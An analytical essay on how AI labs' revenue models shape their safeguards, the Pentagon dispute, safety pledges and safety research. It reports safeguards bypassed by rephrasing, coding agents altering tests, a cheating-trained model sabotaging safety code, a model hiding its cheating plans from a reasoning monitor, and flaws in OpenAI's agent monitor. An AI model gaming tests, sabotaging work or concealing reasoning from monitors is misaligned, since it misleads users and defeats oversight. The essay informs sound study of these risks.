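These safeguards limit sales to some customers and make sales to others possible. They barely affect a programmer who never asks about hacking, but a security company that needs to find weaknesses in its clients' software may be denied the capabilities it wanted to buy. It has to seek access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's trusted programs for cybersecurity and life sciences. FIS, a financial technology company, has tested Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems through one such program, Project Glasswing.

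Without the safeguards, Anthropic would probably have had to limit a model this capable to a small group of approved users or accept a much greater risk of misuse. This gave it a strong commercial reason to research safeguards, even though they can make answers less helpful, which no customer wants.

Customers also want to know when a safeguard is affecting their work. Anthropic initially obscured when Fable's safeguards applied, then apologized after AI researchers criticized it. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said (Fortune, 2026). Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to get around, but customers then can't tell whether the model is incapable of a task or has been restricted from doing it.

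According to media reports summarized by Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities simply by rephrasing a question, then took the finding to the White House. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. It restored Fable on July 1, after almost three weeks, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026). Amazon's part in this was surprising because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells Claude. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

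The suspension gave all the labs a financial reason to make their safeguards harder to evade. It also showed that the government can stop sales of a model that businesses want to buy.

OpenAI has comparable programs. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced less restricted access for vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people and companies that verify their identity do defensive security work with fewer refusals. Google's limited first release of Gemini 4 Carbon followed the same approach.

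All three labs restrict these abilities despite their different sources of revenue, so the shared danger explains the restrictions better than revenue does. An enterprise-led lab can run such a program more easily because it already has contracts with many of the companies it needs to vet. Checking millions of individual subscribers would be much harder.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

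The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June its head, Pete Hegseth, rejected a petition to change the designation, according to Fortune.

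The contract was small for Anthropic. The Pentagon had agreed in July 2025 to pay at most $200 million, about 2 percent of Anthropic's run rate at the end of that year even if the full amount had been paid within twelve months. The designation was more threatening because it can discourage military contractors, and other companies that hope to work with the government, from using Claude. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It also warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

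The courts have disagreed. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the two rulings concern parallel designations under different laws. The firm also notes that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

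That argument could affect other safety measures too. A lab can enforce limits on a model's use only if it keeps some control over the model after selling access. A bank may welcome that control when it helps catch a thief, but a military may worry that a supplier could change or withdraw a tool during an operation. Anthropic's sudden shutdown of Fable in June made this worry more concrete, although the government had ordered it.

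OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman wrote that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These principles sound much like what Anthropic had wanted, but OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and policy, its own technical safeguards and staff with security clearances to maintain the limits. After criticism, it added more explicit wording about surveillance in early March. The Pentagon seems to have objected less to the two principles than to letting a supplier set limits beyond those in the law.

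Revenue does little to explain why the two labs acted differently. Anthropic depended more on large customers than OpenAI did, so it had more to lose by frightening them, yet it was the lab that refused the Pentagon. Its founders' beliefs are a better explanation. Later in the year, Anthropic could compromise with banks over data retention because a technical design gave both sides most of what they wanted. No design could have done that in the dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to be free to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons when Anthropic wanted to rule out that use.

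## Safety research that no customer pays for

A bank will pay for protection against prompt injection because it loses money when an attack succeeds. Other dangers would affect everyone. Anthropic, for example, tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). No single customer has much reason to pay to reduce such a risk, because people who paid nothing would benefit just as much.

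Three kinds of safety research have no paying customer. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings and explain why it behaves as it does. Others study models that deceive people or pursue aims of their own, often by deliberately training a model to do so. Labs also prepare for systems far more capable than today's, whose work people may be unable to check.

If a lab's revenue determined how much of this safety research it did, Google DeepMind should do the most, because it can draw on search profits. Anthropic might come second, since businesses value models that behave predictably. OpenAI would come last, because most ChatGPT users would never notice the difference the research made.

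### Three ways to justify the bill

Anthropic argues that it needs commercial success to do this research well. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them, and customers' money helps pay for building them. Anthropic also says, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. The argument relies on the assumption that other companies would build such models anyway.

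There is some evidence of that influence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. But a reputation for caution can also reduce a lab's influence. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "political backlash" over its safety views, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

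Critics reply that Anthropic's success speeds up the danger it wants to study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, describes Anthropic as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. Anthropic's success also prompted OpenAI's turn toward coding in March 2026, which supports the critics. But OpenAI had declared its previous code red over Google, so it would have been racing a competitor even without Anthropic.

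The disagreement is over how much safety research Anthropic adds and how much it shortens the time left to do that research. For example, if the world without Anthropic would do 100 units of safety research a year and reach dangerous systems in five years, the total would be 500 units. If Anthropic raises the yearly amount to 130 but brings those systems forward by one year, the total is 520, a small gain. If it brings them forward by 18 months, the total is 455, a loss. Nobody knows the real numbers, and reasonable estimates could support either side.

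Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost and building a relatively strong safety culture, but still considers that culture inadequate. In his reading of the prospectus, he also writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". If he is right, the safety research that Anthropic's customers don't pay for depends heavily on the company's founders staying.

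OpenAI's justification is that it learns from its users. In 2023 it argued for releasing progressively more powerful systems and learning from each one. It now expects human-level AI to arrive gradually rather than in a single moment, which makes learning along the way seem more feasible. Large numbers of users do find problems that a lab's own tests miss, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. OpenAI also searches real conversations for kinds of misbehavior that its researchers had not thought to test for.

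This method works best for failures that people can see and a company can reverse. The version before that had flattered users more mildly, which drew much less protest. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of monitoring would give users even less to report.

Google DeepMind has less need to justify this research by its sales. In April 2025 its researchers published a long technical plan for preventing severe harm from human-level AI. To guard against models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, they proposed training the models to behave well and securing the systems around them in case the training fails.

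Even at Google DeepMind, which has a parent company's money, safety research has become more practical. In December 2025 the lab's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and turned to methods it could test on specific tasks. The team cited rapid progress in AI and interpretability's mixed record, not commercial pressure. But a parent's funding also brings oversight by its managers. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of its executives.

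### The superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led a new team to work on it.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it acquired later. Friar's figures put OpenAI's capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the first figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the second. (The real amount may have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

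The team didn't get even that much, people familiar with its work told Fortune in May 2024. They said OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for processors, although the requests never came close to 20 percent. They also said it was never clear how the company meant to calculate the share. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic.

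His account fits the idea that revenue steers research, since ChatGPT needed the same scarce chips as the team. But the team had also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever. He had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he never regained his standing at OpenAI after Altman returned. Without that conflict, the team might have fared better under the same revenue model.

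The promise failed as a public commitment because no one outside the company could check how much the team received. OpenAI published no yearly schedule and no account of the amount, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only from people willing to talk to a reporter.

Labs still disclose very little about their safety staffing. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all responded without giving a number, though OpenAI listed eight areas of work and Anthropic named several teams. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+".

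Grants to outside researchers are easier to see. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about five hours of its 2025 revenue, to an alignment fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety research distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic pays and supervises visiting researchers for four months at a time.

A much larger sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as one of its main areas. The money will also go to other causes, such as curing disease, so safety research could receive far less. Still, the foundation is wealthy because OpenAI's shares are valuable, so Anthropic's argument that commercial success can pay for safety also applies to its consumer-led rival.

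### What the paper counts show

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of the labs' technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The list includes work on interpretability, deceptive models and tests for dangerous abilities.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
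| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 |

The totals partly match the prediction, since OpenAI's is the lowest. But a different lab had the highest count in each full year, and changes in how the three labs earned money don't explain that. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024, yet its count peaked that year, probably in part because papers appear months after the work behind them. Staff moves may also have mattered, since Leike was at Anthropic when its count nearly doubled.

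Anthropic's revenue grew about 110-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the number of papers it published not quite tripled. In the first five months of 2026 it published at a rate of about 19 a year, no faster than in 2025, although its sales were growing very quickly. If the extra revenue paid for more safety research, most of that research did not appear as papers.

Similar totals can also be very different shares of a lab's work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credited Google and DeepMind together with 969 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, and Anthropic with 62. Extreme risks therefore make up a much larger share of Anthropic's published research than of Google's. The comparison is rough, because the study took Google's papers from a research database and Anthropic's from the company's own website.

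Strauss and colleagues looked mainly at what companies leave out of their research. They examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies, including all three labs, and six American universities. The companies focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes uses or harms such as medical advice, persuasion, misinformation and coding errors.

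After dividing shared papers among institutions, the team counted only six corporate papers on a group of behaviors that included flattery, persuasion, addiction and gaming a training score. None covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. The data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o. The gap is large, although the search covered only titles and abstracts and so probably missed some work.

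By this count, companies published more on controlling models in general than on harms their own products might already be causing, which complicates the idea that labs neglect whatever customers don't buy. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to two influences. A company has little reason to publish evidence that could help someone sue it, and many safety researchers entered the field because they were worried about human extinction. The second influence has more to do with whom the labs hired than with commercial incentives.

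### Why papers are a poor measure of spending

A paper that prompts an existing model may cost a few thousand dollars in computing, while one that trains several large models for comparison may cost millions, yet each counts as one paper. Publishing also helps a lab recruit staff and improve its reputation, which favors striking results over routine checks.

Competition can also lead labs to withhold research. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company may have deliberately kept work from rivals. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's study of how AI affects Anthropic's research. A lab could therefore do more safety work and publish less of it, especially if the work also reveals how to build better models.

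Some of the most expensive safety measures produce no paper. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 14 percent a month in the third quarter. If slower training delayed all of that growth by two weeks, later revenue would be about 6 percent lower, or some $400 million a month at October's pace. The true cost was probably far smaller, since much of the growth came from models already on sale, but even a tenth of that estimate would exceed all the grants to outside researchers that OpenAI announced in February.

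Both labs accepted this kind of cost despite earning money differently. Their common reason seems to have been the incidents themselves.

### Grades, weakened pledges and METR's reviews

The *AI Safety Index* aims to assess more than papers. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The category closest to research that no customer pays for covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in that category, and Google DeepMind received a D. The institute found no explicit strategy from any of the three for keeping such systems under control.

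Anthropic's overall lead therefore came from other categories, such as governance and information sharing. The grades also partly reflect the institute's own views, because one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized.

The companies' changing promises are easier to verify than grades. All three labs once said they would pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that all three have weakened those pledges. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it "would" put further development on hold, and in its second that a response "may" involve doing so. Later versions contain no such commitment. OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable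 safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the graders, said that companies now plan to release new systems even if that is demonstrably unsafe. The labs would reply that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue. All three labs moved in the same direction, although one is consumer-led, one is enterprise-led and one is a unit of a profitable parent, so competition explains the change better than revenue does.

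METR's reviews come closer to testing the quality of safety work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all took part, so a lab's business model did not determine whether it allowed outside review.

In October, METR published separate reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. The reviewers based this more on the limits of the models' abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards, and did not think the company's report could confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed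 nothing.

METR found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected safeguards in use, but METR had not checked the fixes. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that the monitor ran across all its standard internal coding agents. METR estimated, however, that some activity by OpenAI's more capable models was not eligible for monitoring, a gap that a count of published papers would not show.

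The two reviews can't show which lab is safer, because one assessed a written argument and the other assessed software. Better methods may not settle the question soon. Cotra points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Some safety research becomes commercially useful years after it begins. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better. They wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell. By 2025, training on human approval had also become one cause of ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users.

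Research on cheating by AI models followed a similar path. In December 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later among Anthropic's founders, described an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The work served no OpenAI customer. The AI earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles hitting the same targets and didn't finish the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

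Programmers ran into the same problem when they began paying for coding agents. An agent told to make a program pass its tests can fix the bug, but it can also alter the tests or write code that works only for the examples in them. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it advertised a result that would once have belonged in a safety paper. It said the new models were 65 percent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them.

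The commercial interest also supports research into more serious dangers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Cheating that annoys customers may therefore be an early sign that a model is dangerous more broadly. A lab that sells coding agents has a commercial reason to look for such cheating and plenty of examples to study.

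But customers and safety researchers do not always want the same remedy. Anthropic found that it could largely prevent the wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. This instruction made the model safer in one respect, but the model still cheated on the tasks, so a customer would still have received bad code.

OpenAI found the opposite difficulty in March 2025. A second model caught much more cheating by a coding model when it could read the coding model's written reasoning, which sometimes included explicit plans to cheat. When researchers penalized the coding model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and often kept cheating. The retrained model might look more trustworthy to a customer reading its reasoning, although it had become harder to monitor.

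Many safety researchers concluded that labs should avoid training on a model's reasoning in this way, but this has been hard to do consistently, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same kind of mistake despite their different customers. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had accidentally trained some released models this way to a limited extent, and said it found no clear evidence of lasting damage. Anthropic's August risk report also covered exposure of its models' reasoning to grading, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this happened "quite a lot".

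Buyers of coding agents will pay to have fewer projects fail, and they can compare labs by counting the failures. They have no similar way to tell an honest model from one that has learned to hide its cheating until the stakes are higher, and both are worth the same to them as long as the code works.
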